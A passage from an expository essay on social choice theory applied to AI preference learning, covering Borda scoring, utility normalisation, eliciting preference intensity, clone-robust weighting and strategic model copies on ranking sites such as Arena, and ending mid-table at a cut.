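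Fixing the list doesn't settle what should be on it. A wins if the nine people's reference set contains only A and B, but B wins if it also includes C. A's supporters could then propose an option D that the five rank between A and B and the other four rank last, which would give A 20 points and B 17. A deadline would stop further nominations, but the advantage would go to whoever made the best use of the time before it. Including every option anyone could think of isn't neutral either, because the number of options depends on how finely we divide them. It would also mean asking people about options they will never face, and Arrow's argument about observability has some force against that.

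A more principled approach is to draw the reference set at random from some population of options. In a large sample, the normalised Borda score of X is close to the share of that population that the person ranks below X. Once we have chosen the population, this share depends only on the person and X, as the critics demanded. But equal differences in score represent equal differences in utility only if the person's utilities for the population are evenly spread, and a different population would give a different scale. In reward learning, we make the same choice when we decide which answers to compare.

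### Armstrong's conditions

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, encountered a related problem in value learning, the attempt to have AI systems infer what people want. An agent unsure which of several utility functions is right needs a common scale for them, as does a person unsure which of several moral theories that measure value is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* presents his work on this with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In it, the options are plans that each specify what the agent will do after every possible observation. The scale for each function may depend on that function's values over these plans, but not on the other functions.

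They considered five ways to set the scale. We can fix the distance from the worst plan to the best (max–min), from the average to the best (max–mean) or from the worst to the average (mean–min). We can also fix the variance, or the average difference between two randomly chosen plans (mean difference). Armstrong tested these methods on four conditions:

- Utility reflection: turning a utility function upside down turns its scaled version upside down and changes nothing else.
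- Cloning indifference: if two plans have the same utility under every function, removing one of them makes no difference. These are exact duplicates, not just options that people rank next to each other.
- Weak irrelevance: suppose the agent will make one of two observations, and no utility function gives it any reason to care which. Ruling one of them out then makes no difference.
- Strong irrelevance: the same holds when the agent might also make some other observation.

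The last column of the table shows the results of the same tests for Borda scores, which we get by ranking the plans according to each utility function, with half points for ties.

| Condition | Max–min | Max–mean | Mean–min | Mean difference | Variance | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility reflection | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning indifference | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
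| Weak irrelevance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Strong irrelevance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Borda satisfies utility reflection because reversing a ranking of m plans changes a score of s to m − 1 − s, so the difference between any two plans' scores keeps its size but changes sign. Plurality would fail this condition because it scores the best plan above the rest but doesn't score the worst plan below the others ranked under the best.

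Duplicates affect Borda scores. Suppose the agent gives 70% credence to a function that ranks A, B, C and 30% to one that ranks B, C, A. With scores weighted by credence, A beats B by 140 to 130. If an exact duplicate of C is added, B beats A by 230 to 210. Under max–min scaling the duplicate would change nothing, because the best and worst utilities stay the same.

To test weak irrelevance, suppose the agent is evenly split between two utility functions. One gives X, Y and Z utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. Borda leaves the three options tied. Now suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss before it acts, and neither function depends on the result. There are now nine plans, such as "X on heads, Z on tails". Under the first function, "X either way" gets 8 points, "Y either way" gets 5 and "Z either way" gets 0. Under the second, they get 0, 5 and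 8. "Y either way" has the highest total, with 10 points, so adding an irrelevant coin toss breaks the tie. Strong irrelevance fails in the same way if we add another possible observation after which the agent has no choice to make.

Armstrong considers failures of irrelevance a serious worry. An agent may learn whether a distant star's light is slightly redder or bluer, or what colour of ink someone used, and it can't ignore such facts if they affect the scale. A fixed reference set doesn't solve this for Borda, because someone still has to decide whether to list three plans or nine. One reader of Armstrong's post warned more generally that methods that go through all possible plans are often impractical, and that an adversary could exploit them by choosing which plans to list.

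The coin does bring the scores closer to the utilities, though. On the 0-to-1 scale, Y's score rises from 0.5 to 0.625 under the first function, where its utility is 0.9. If its utility were 0.1, the coin would lower its score to 0.375. Unlike the ranking of X, Y and Z, the ranking of the nine plans contains information about intensity, because it shows whether "Y either way" is better or worse than an even chance of X or Z.

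Max–min scaling passes all four tests but doesn't satisfy IIA. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, neither does any other scaling method that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Suppose two people have utilities of 10 for A and 9 for B, and a third has 0 for A and 10 for B. If we scale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, A wins by 2 to 1. Now add C, which is worth 0 to the first two people and 5 to the third. B's scaled utility for the first two rises to 0.9, so B wins by 2.8 to 2. The result can therefore depend on the list whenever we use the listed options to set each person's scale, even if we don't use ranks. If the original utilities were already in a common unit, B was better by 28 to 20, and there was no need to rescale them.

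## The view that intensity should be asked for

We could tell that B was better in that example, by 28 to 20, only because we knew the three people's utilities, which can't be worked out from their rankings. On another view, this makes the search for the right score vector a distraction. Carla and Dev submit the same ballot, so every score vector gives them the same numbers, and telling them apart requires asking them for more than a ranking.

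AI developers often collect even less than a ranking. They show someone two answers to a prompt, and that person picks one. Enough of these choices might seem to reveal intensity anyway, since people choose more consistently when one option is much better. The Bradley–Terry model expresses this idea. If g is a person's utility for X minus their utility for Y, the person picks X with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

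A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Statisticians call a function that turns gaps into choice probabilities a link.

### Identical comparisons, opposite welfare

Suppose each member of a large population compares X and Y once. Here are two populations that the results can't distinguish:

| Population | Share of people | Chance of picking X | Utility gap in favour of X |
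|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 55% | 0.201 |
| Second | 75% | 73% | 0.995 |
| Second | 25% | 1% | −4.595 |

X wins 55% of the comparisons in both populations. In the first, X is better by 0.20 on average, while in the second Y is better by 0.40. Asking more people wouldn't help distinguish the two populations, because each new answer is an independent draw with a 55% chance of favouring X in either case.

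This happens because the link is curved. Raising a gap from 1 to 4.6 adds only 26 percentage points to the chance of picking the better option, so the strong feelings of the 25% barely affect the totals. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the same thing can happen with any link that isn't a straight line. With a straight line, the average win rate would reveal the average gap. *Distortion of AI Alignment* mentions a simpler model in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so the vote counts are unbiased estimates of total utility.

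The paper also shows that pairwise choices can give no indication of which of many options is best. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a gap of 1 gives a 99.3% chance of picking the better option. About 20% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A is therefore worth 0.20 on average and every other option 0.08, but every pair of options splits the population evenly. If each person compares only one pair, no method can find A except by luck.

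### Paying for better answers

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a related argument about a single AI developer's preferences. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. A is the better model even though B wins two of the three comparisons.

Their proof needs only two prompts and two models, each better on one of the prompts. Two developers could agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any training method that uses only those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, and one developer gets the wrong model.

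The theorem covers comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't rule out learning about intensity from other ordinal questions, such as whether the developer prefers A to B overall. Ranking whole plans helped in the same way in the coin-toss example. But comparing whole models is slow, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that choosing between two leading chatbots might take someone weeks.

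They asked five labellers for amounts of money instead. The labellers saw pairs of answers, picked the better one and stated the most they would happily pay, hypothetically, to get it in place of the other. In some cases they gave the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgments on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The labellers reported that stating an amount made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer. One of them gave 6.34 for a proper answer about data structures over an error message, and 0.13 for a slightly better explanation of the term "nuclear family".

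Whitfill and Slocum then adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a language model on comparisons. Standard DPO trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Their version also trains it to match the size of the stated gap. They compared the two methods in three experiments.

In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. In 90% of 401 cases, the new method favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83% for standard DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which the new one was right in 44 and standard DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both choices were treated as right when the labeller was indifferent.

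The second experiment used simulated preferences from a reward model, a program that scores answers. The new method scored 50% higher on average, and did better after 2,000 training steps than standard DPO did after 14,000. Since the method received the exact gaps between scores, the experiment shows that accurate intensities help, but not whether people can supply them.

The third used the real judgments. The first five rows below show how often the trained model favoured the answer that the labeller preferred.

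| Measure | Standard DPO | With willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by the AI model Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

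The new method got about as many pairs right as standard DPO, but it did better on the important ones and worse on style. This is the result one would hope for, although guessing would score 50% on the first row. The advantage depends on how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. With a looser limit, the new method scored 65% on the first row and standard DPO scored 50%. With a tighter limit, both scored 34%.

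These results support asking for intensity when using one person's preferences to make trade-offs between prompts. They are weaker evidence about trade-offs between people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which removes any sign that one labeller has more at stake than another. Labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

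### Asking for a little more

Several methods need less than a full set of utilities. One is to repeat the question. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study estimates such as the following. If someone picks X over Y in W of d comparisons, estimate the gap as

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

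With d = 1 this is 1 or −1, an ordinary vote. With more repeats, its expected value approaches the true gap. In the second population above, the average estimate doesn't favour Y until each person has answered 12 times. As the difference in average utility shrinks, the number of repeats needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over that difference, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. They assume that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same known steepness, and that a person's repeated answers are independent. Independence is doubtful, because people remember what they have just said. Repeats are also scarce. One Chatbot Arena dataset has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

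*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single comparison per person can be enough to find the option with the highest average utility. In its model, a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, and researchers can find pairs of options that differ in any mix of features. Answers about many different pairs reveal the average weights. This result is consistent with the two-population example because the paper also scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. That scaling rules out a population in which some people care much more than others, so the model assumes part of what we wanted to measure.

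If each person makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between X and Y from one that is split between strong supporters of each. This difference matters to anyone who cares about inequality. Under the same assumptions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences, and so does one question about whether a preference is strong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise finds that pairs of answers from the same person help estimate how much people's utility gaps vary, which most practical methods can't estimate from anonymous comparisons.

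A third method is to ask people for the best of three options. The two nearly identical bus routes show why this helps. If people are equally likely to prefer any route to any other, every two-way comparison splits evenly, whether or not two of the routes are copies. But when people choose among all three, the different route gets half the choices if the other two are copies, and a third if all three are unrelated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that best-of-three choices reveal both the average utilities and the correlations between them. They assume that utilities are normally distributed, and they must fix the overall scale by convention.

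Response times are another source of evidence of intensity, and software can record them easily. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Evidence builds up faster when the utility gap is larger, so the answer tends to come sooner. The model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the times. Echenique and colleagues count each choice for or against X with a weight that depends on its response time t. For quick answers the weight is roughly b/t − 1/b, where b is the threshold. The average of these weighted choices approaches the average utility gap, even if each person answers anonymously and only once.

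This requires everyone to have the same threshold, so that a slow answer reflects a small gap rather than caution. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. The gain is small, and the target was itself estimated from each person's choices. With long AI answers, researchers would also have to separate reading time from hesitation.

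Finally, we can add a few rating questions to a ranking. Ge and colleagues cite earlier findings that even a few bits of information about utilities can reduce the welfare loss. For example, we can ask whether someone's middle option is closer to their favourite or to their last choice. If every position between the two is equally likely, the best estimate for the middle option becomes 0.75 or 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the average squared error falls by three quarters. The answers would also let us tell Carla and Dev apart. But this method relies on people being able to judge such gaps and answering honestly.

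### The case against measured intensities

Maskin doubts that we can find out people's utilities at all. If someone claims to prefer X to Y, we can offer both and see which one they take. He knows of no similar test for a claim to prefer X strongly, except one based on preferences about risk. For example, we could find out whether someone would give up a guaranteed Y for an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of Z. But a person who refuses may like Y nearly as much as X, or may just dislike gambling. Maskin also doubts that attitudes to risk are morally relevant when the options involve no uncertainty, as in an election between candidates.

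Researchers can test willingness to pay by charging people, and Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found stated and real payments to be broadly similar. Such a test measures an option's value relative to money. If an extra dollar is worth five times as much to Ben as to Ann, Ann will pay five times as much for the same benefit. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by assuming that a dollar is equally valuable however much someone has. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation would remove Ann's advantage, but it would also remove any real difference in stakes.

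People may also exaggerate. Suppose two people prefer X by 1 each and a third prefers Y by 1.5. X should win by 2 to 1.5, but the third person can change the result by claiming a gap of 10. Nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two options, so Maskin considers measured utilities much more open to misrepresentation than rankings. Setting a maximum score doesn't solve this, because if everyone claims the largest gap allowed, the total only counts supporters and no longer reflects intensity. Response times have a similar weakness, since anyone who knows that quick answers count for more can answer quickly. Paid labellers have less reason to exaggerate than voters do.

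Even honest people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that the share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. If everyone rates every option, differences in average don't affect the result, but differences in how often people use the extremes can. The annotator with 81% extreme scores may feel more strongly than the others or may just habitually use the ends of the scale. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely with the group consensus when they compared pairs than when they gave ratings.

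### Evidence that could decide between them

Imperfect measurements of intensity could still be better than rank scores, which use only the order of the options. In Weber's uniform model, the correlation between Borda scores and true utility differences is 0.82 with two options, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with ten. Stated intensities with purely random errors would need a higher correlation than this to do better on their own, so they are most likely to do so when there are few options. Even fairly noisy stated intensities may help when combined with rank scores.

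Measuring these correlations requires a standard other than the stated intensities. The comparison of voting rules on joke ratings took the ratings as the truth, so it can't show whether ratings are accurate. For one person's preferences, choices between packages provide a standard. If Ann says that one improvement is worth more to her than two others together, we can test this by letting her choose between the one and the two. The first experiment by Whitfill and Slocum comes close to this, and its results favour measured intensities over comparisons alone.

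Comparing people is harder, because no choice by Ann or Ben reveals whose gap is larger. Researchers could create known stakes by paying each participant an amount that depends on which option the group chooses. Participants would rank the options and state how much each is worth to them, knowing that their answers affect the outcome. If adding up the stated amounts led to higher total payments than Borda, measured intensities would have passed a test in which participants had a reason to exaggerate. The test would not show whether people can report the strength of their feelings as accurately as they can report a payment.

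## Cloned options and attempts to weight them away

Nearly identical options, such as the two bus routes, also cause problems when rankings are the only data. They distort Borda scores in two ways, and the usual fix, giving them less weight, fully corrects only one.

Clones are options that every person ranks next to each other, though different people can put them in different orders. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed that voting methods should be independent of clones. If we remove one of several clones, the non-clones should win or lose as before, and if a clone would have won, one of the remaining clones should win. This condition is weaker than IIA because it applies only to options that all voters rank side by side. It covers more cases than Armstrong's cloning condition because one of Tideman's clones can be better than another.

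Borda does not satisfy independence of clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, lists the few well-known methods that do, including instant-runoff voting and Tideman's own method, ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts the results of two-way contests from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any result that would complete a cycle.

### How copies change Borda totals

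Three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Then someone adds B′, a slightly worse version of B, and everyone ranks it just below B.

| People | Ranking | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, B′ | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, B′, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now beats A 7 to 6. B gains a point on each of the five ballots because it ranks above its copy, while A gains a point only on the three ballots that rank it above B.

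Copies of a third option can also change the result. Suppose seven people rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C and one ranks B, C, A. A leads B by 16 points to 13. If we replace C with five copies that everyone ranks as tied, B leads by 53 to 52. Only one person ranks C between A and B, and that ranking gives B one more point relative to A for each copy. With k copies, A's lead is 4 − k, so B beats A when there are five or more copies, even though seven of the ten people prefer A to B.

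### Splitting the weight among copies

A natural repair is to give each option a weight and split one option's weight among its copies. On each ballot, an option scores the total weight of the options below it minus the total weight of those above it. If all weights are 1, this is the version of the Borda score that MacAskill and colleagues use.

In the ten-voter example, let A and B have weight 1 and let the five copies of C have weight 0.2 each. A scores 12 and B scores 6, as they would if there were a single C with weight 1. Adding more copies doesn't change their combined weight, so it can't change the order of A and B.

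If A has weight 1 and B and B′ have weight ½ each, the result for the five voters depends on how they rank B against B′.

| Ranking of the copies | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks B and B′ as tied | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Everyone ranks B above B′ | 1 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

If the voters rank the copies as tied, A wins, as it did before B′ was added. If all five voters rank B strictly above B′, B gains half a point from each, which is enough to win. B wins in this case because the two copies share their weight equally. A would win if B′ got less than 0.4 of that shared weight, but someone would have to know that B′ is the copy that deserves less.

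The bus routes show that this can matter for welfare. With 45% of people ranking X, Z, Y and 55% ranking Y, X, Z, the route without a copy, Y, had the higher expected welfare. If X and Z have half weight each, X still beats Y, by 40 points to 10 for every hundred voters. Y wins only if we also treat X and Z as tied on every ballot, which gives Y 10 and X −10. A full repair must therefore split the weight between copies and stop them from scoring points against each other. Both require deciding which options are copies.

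### Weights from a measure of possible options

MacAskill and colleagues weight each option by its size under a measure over the space of possible options, much as area measures the size of a plot of land. If we divide an option into finer ones, the sizes of the parts add up to the size of the whole. Listing five ways of doing C instead of C itself therefore doesn't increase the total weight.

In 2019, Tarsney objected that it is unclear whether any natural measure can keep the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. The ten voters' rankings illustrate the worry if we read them as moral theories with 10% credence each. B beats A whenever C has more than two thirds of the total weight. Suppose C is staying at home, and the measure counts the different ways of carrying out an option. There are more ways to stay at home in a large house than in a small flat, so the measure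 could favour B for the owner of the house and A for the tenant of the flat, even though they have the same moral beliefs and neither will stay at home.

Giving equal weight to each morally distinct kind of action would avoid this, but moral theories disagree about which differences matter, so any way of dividing actions into kinds would favour some theories over others.

### Weights from first places

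Nehring takes the weights from the ballots. Under the Pluri-Borda rule, an option's weight is the share of people who rank it first. If we draw two people at random, an option's score corresponds to the probability that the first person prefers it to the second person's favourite, with a tie counting as half.

Two conditions are enough to derive these weights. First, an option gets no weight if everyone prefers some other option to it. Second, when two groups merge, the new weights are the average of the old ones, in proportion to group size. In a group whose members all have the same ranking, everyone prefers the top option to every other, so it gets all the weight. Any electorate can be divided into such groups, so each option's weight must equal its share of first places.

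This rule handles both earlier examples. B′ has no first places, so B gains nothing by beating it, and A wins. The copies of C have no first places either, and A wins by seven votes to three. But the rule can still go wrong when a clone is somebody's favourite:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, A |

B and C are clones, since nobody ranks A between them. Without C, A beats B by 6 to 5. With C on the ballot, the weights are in the ratio 6:3:2, which gives A a total of 5 and B a total of 8. B wins because it gets nine votes against C, compared with A's six.

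Nehring proves that changing the weights doesn't solve this problem: the rule violates independence of clones whenever the weights change continuously with the ballots and every option that is someone's favourite has some weight. Pluri-Borda satisfies a weaker criterion, which covers only clones that split the voters evenly. Nehring thinks the full criterion is too strict, because C has a fair share of the combined weight of B and C, and B really does better than A against C. Someone who regards C as a mere copy of B will consider these poor reasons to elect B over a majority's favourite.

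Weights that depend on the ballots have another drawback. If the two people who rank C first move B to the top, C loses all its weight and A wins by 6 to 5. B loses the election because two people ranked it higher, which can't happen under a positional scoring rule.

Pluri-Borda scores are also hard to interpret as one person's utilities. Ann's score for an option depends on how many other people rank first each option that she ranks below it, so the implied gap between her first and second choices can grow when other people's first choices change.

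### Weights from distance

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's answers to a question tend to cluster around a few ideas, each of which can appear in many paraphrases. The number of versions of an idea in the data therefore depends on how the model generates text as well as on what people like. These near copies matter for training because the usual way of learning scores from pairwise comparisons would, with ideal data, rank answers by their Borda scores.

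Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, and they then add a near copy of the answer at (1, 1).

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
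|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes most of the original's weight because it lies between the original and most of the empty space. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. When we use these weights in training, the learned scores rank the answers by their weighted win rates, just as an unweighted method ranks them by ordinary win rates.

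Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near copy of an existing answer hardly affects the learned scores. For any positive tolerance, there must be a distance such that if an answer is added within that distance of an existing one, the two get scores within the tolerance of each other and no existing answer's score changes by more than the tolerance. They prove that the standard method fails this test and that the weighted one passes, provided that the comparisons in the data match the population's preferences.

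The theorem also assumes that a person's utility changes only gradually with distance and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Together, these assumptions remove the problem that splitting the weight left unsolved. Even if everyone prefers B to its near copy B′, each person chooses B only slightly more than half the time, so B can't gain much by beating B′.

The assumption that similar answers are about equally good can fail when small differences in wording matter. Two answers about the dose of a medicine may differ only in the position of a decimal point. A similarity measure based on wording would place them close together, but every competent annotator would strongly prefer the correct one.

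Procaccia and colleagues had one of OpenAI's language models write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained scoring models on two datasets, one of which had additional near copies of descriptions. Under the standard method, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score without the copies, and those focused on art had the highest with them. Under the weighted method, each topic's average was about the same with and without the copies. Procaccia and colleagues present this as an illustration and warn that real answers may not fall into such distinct groups. The experiment doesn't show how often copies distort training in practice.

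### Does weighting remove the arbitrariness?

Distance-based weights approximate what the standard method would learn if the data contained every answer in the space. They replace the list of answers with a much larger reference set, in which each region counts according to its volume. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen space and distance, so someone still has to specify when two answers count as close.

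This choice can decide the winner. Suppose A, B and C in the ten-voter example are answers of 10, 100 and 500 words, and possible answers run from 10 to 1,000 words. If distance is the difference in length, C is nearest to every length above 300 words, so it gets 71% of the weight. That is more than two thirds, so B wins. If we measure length on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling the length always covers the same distance, C gets 33% and A wins. Both scales are reasonable, and both protect against near copies.

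Weights therefore move the arbitrary choice from the list of options to the measure of similarity. This is an improvement if we can fix the measure before anyone submits options, because people then gain little by adding paraphrases. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, look for clone-robust weights in any space that has a distance, but we still have to choose the distance.

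How serious this problem is depends on what the scores are for. If they estimate hidden utilities, evidence can help researchers choose the measure. Two options are copies to the extent that people who like one also like the other about equally, which researchers can investigate with ratings or best-of-three choices. If the scores are meant to give each ranking equal influence, no such evidence is available. Unequal weights even work against that aim, because the distance between a ballot's top and bottom scores then depends on which options the voter placed there.

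### When copies are imperfect

In an election with thousands of voters, someone will almost always rank another candidate between two similar ones. Delemazure asks whether methods that are independent of clones still work when a few voters separate the pair. A simple example rules out the strictest version of this requirement:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C |
| 50 | C, B, A |
| 1 | A, C, B |

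B and C are clones, and all but one of the 101 people rank A next to B. Suppose we require near clones to replace each other just as clones do. If A wins, B should win after A withdraws, but C beats B by 51 to 50. If B wins, C should win after B withdraws, but A beats C by 51 to 50. If C wins, B should win after C withdraws, but A beats B by 51 to 50. Every method that follows the majority between two options therefore violates the requirement. In a larger electorate, the same violation occurs with an even smaller share of voters ranking C between A and B.

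Delemazure also tests a weaker requirement, that we can remove at least one of the two near clones without changing whether the pair or some other option wins. With four or more options, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs can fail even this weaker requirement, no matter how few voters separate the pair. With three options and a single winner, ranked pairs always passes, and instant-runoff voting passes if at most a third of the voters separate the pair.

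These results are compatible with the guarantee for weighted training because they define a near copy differently. Delemazure allows a few voters to rank near clones at opposite ends of the ballot, while Procaccia and colleagues assume that each person's utilities for them are close. Their guarantee also concerns scores, so a near copy can still change the winner if the top two scores are almost equal.

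To see how common clones are, Delemazure examined three collections of rankings. None of 1,070 local elections in Scotland contained clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. But there were many near clones. 99.4% of the pairs that at least 80% of voters ranked side by side belonged to the same party. Clones appeared in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions, where a few judges ranked the skaters. They also appeared in 37% of 2,581 small discussion groups, in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their opinions.

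The table shows how often removing one option from a pair left the result unchanged. Near clones are pairs that at least 80% of voters, but not all, ranked side by side.

| Pairs | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, discussion groups | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Near clones, discussion groups | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Near clones, Scottish elections | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
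| All pairs, discussion groups | 62% | 62% | 54% | 48% |
| All pairs, Scottish elections | 76% | 78% | 72% | 66% |

Methods that are independent of clones were also more robust to near clones, although independence doesn't guarantee this. In the skating data, removing a clone or near clone never changed the result under any of the four methods, because most competitions had a clear winner. Borda's sensitivity to clones therefore matters most in close contests.

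Ballots alone don't reliably show which options are copies. When Delemazure generated random rankings of four options by five voters, 17% of the profiles contained clones by chance. A rule that reduced the weight of every pair of clones would therefore often penalise unrelated options.

Finding near copies can also be computationally hard. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple method for finding all sets of options that a given number of voters rank consecutively. It checks every unbroken run of options on every ballot, because each such set must form a run on at least one ballot. With ten options and 100 voters, there are at most 5,500 runs to check. But if every voter may place a few other options between the set's members, deciding whether there is a near-clone set of a given size is NP-complete, so no efficient general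 method is known. The paper also gives an algorithm that is practical when the number of intervening options is small.

### Adding copies to win a ranking of AI models

Companies have a reason to submit copies of their models to websites such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which rank AI models by users' votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that copies can help a company even if all voters agree about how good the models are. With a limited number of votes, each model's estimated score depends partly on luck. A second copy gives the company another chance at a high score, and its best rank depends only on the higher of the two. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. A company that enters five copies instead of one raises its chance to 5/14, or about 36%.

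This gain would disappear with unlimited votes, unlike the gains in the five-voter and ten-voter examples. But Arena's votes are limited, and the top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. When Hays and colleagues simulated votes, assuming that Arena's published scores from January 2026 were exactly right, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy.

Hays and colleagues propose that each company must rank its own models, and that no model can score higher than one its company ranked above it. This doesn't require a measure of similarity. Suppose two copies of a model have estimated scores of 5 and 8. The company's best score would normally be 8, but under this rule it is 5 if the company happened to rank the lower-scoring copy first. On average, entering both copies is then no better than entering one. Hays and colleagues prove that any remaining advantage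 from copies becomes negligible when there are enough models and votes.

The rule can hurt companies that rank their models honestly. If a company's strongest model has bad luck, its low score also holds down the models listed below it. One of those might otherwise have come first in a separate ranking of models whose weights are public, so the company may prefer to list it first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying a company's ranking only to models that the votes haven't clearly separated. The rule also depends on knowing who made each model, so a company could evade it by entering a copy under another name.

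Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, tested what happens when copies are added without strategic intent. They simulated eight AI agents on 50 tasks and then added eight slightly altered copies of randomly chosen agents. The table shows the share of pairs among the original eight that were ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds of comparisons.

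| Method | Without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Elo, the chess rating system, is here a version of the Bradley–Terry model, so it orders the agents by Borda score when there are enough evenly spread comparisons. In theory, Elo is vulnerable to clones and ranked pairs is not, but Elo made fewer errors in this test. One likely reason is that each pair had about 80 comparisons after the copies were added, down from 360, and ranked pairs relies on getting individual contests right. The copies were also random, so they didn't consistently favour one agent. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when someone chooses which agent to copy.

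Averaging the agents' scores was the most accurate method, since an agent's average doesn't depend on which other agents are present. But when Lanctot and colleagues used results from 57 Atari games, without copies, averaging put 26% of the pairs in the wrong order and Elo 1%. They had rescaled each game's scores to 0–100, but the gaps on different games may still not have been comparable. They also judged each method against the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings from the individual games, which favours methods that use only the order of the scores.

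## How much welfare is lost when intensity is unknown

When a rule based on rankings picks the wrong option, the loss may be trivial or enormous, and the ballots don't show which. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of how bad it can get. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

(welfare of the best option) / (welfare of the option the rule chooses),

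over all profiles and all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 3 means that the chosen option always provides at least a third of the best attainable welfare.

A ratio of welfare, unlike a difference, depends on where the zero is. If X is worth 0.1 to everyone and Y is worth 0.01, X is ten times as good. Adding 0.5 to both utilities changes nobody's preferences, but X is then only about 1.2 times as good. Work on distortion assumes that no utility is negative, so an option worth 0 is as bad as possible.

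The analysis usually also limits how much one person can have at stake. Without a limit, even choosing the winner by lottery can't guarantee much of the possible welfare. If each of m options is someone's favourite, at least one of them has a probability of 1/m or less, and its supporter may care more than everyone else combined. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual restrictions, which are that each person's utilities add up to 1 (unit-sum), that each person's best option is worth 1 (unit-range), or that each option is worth either 0 or 1, with at least one worth 1 (approval). All three assume that people's utilities are on a common scale.

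### Why Borda has no guarantee

Three people rank four options:

| Ranking | A | B | C | D |
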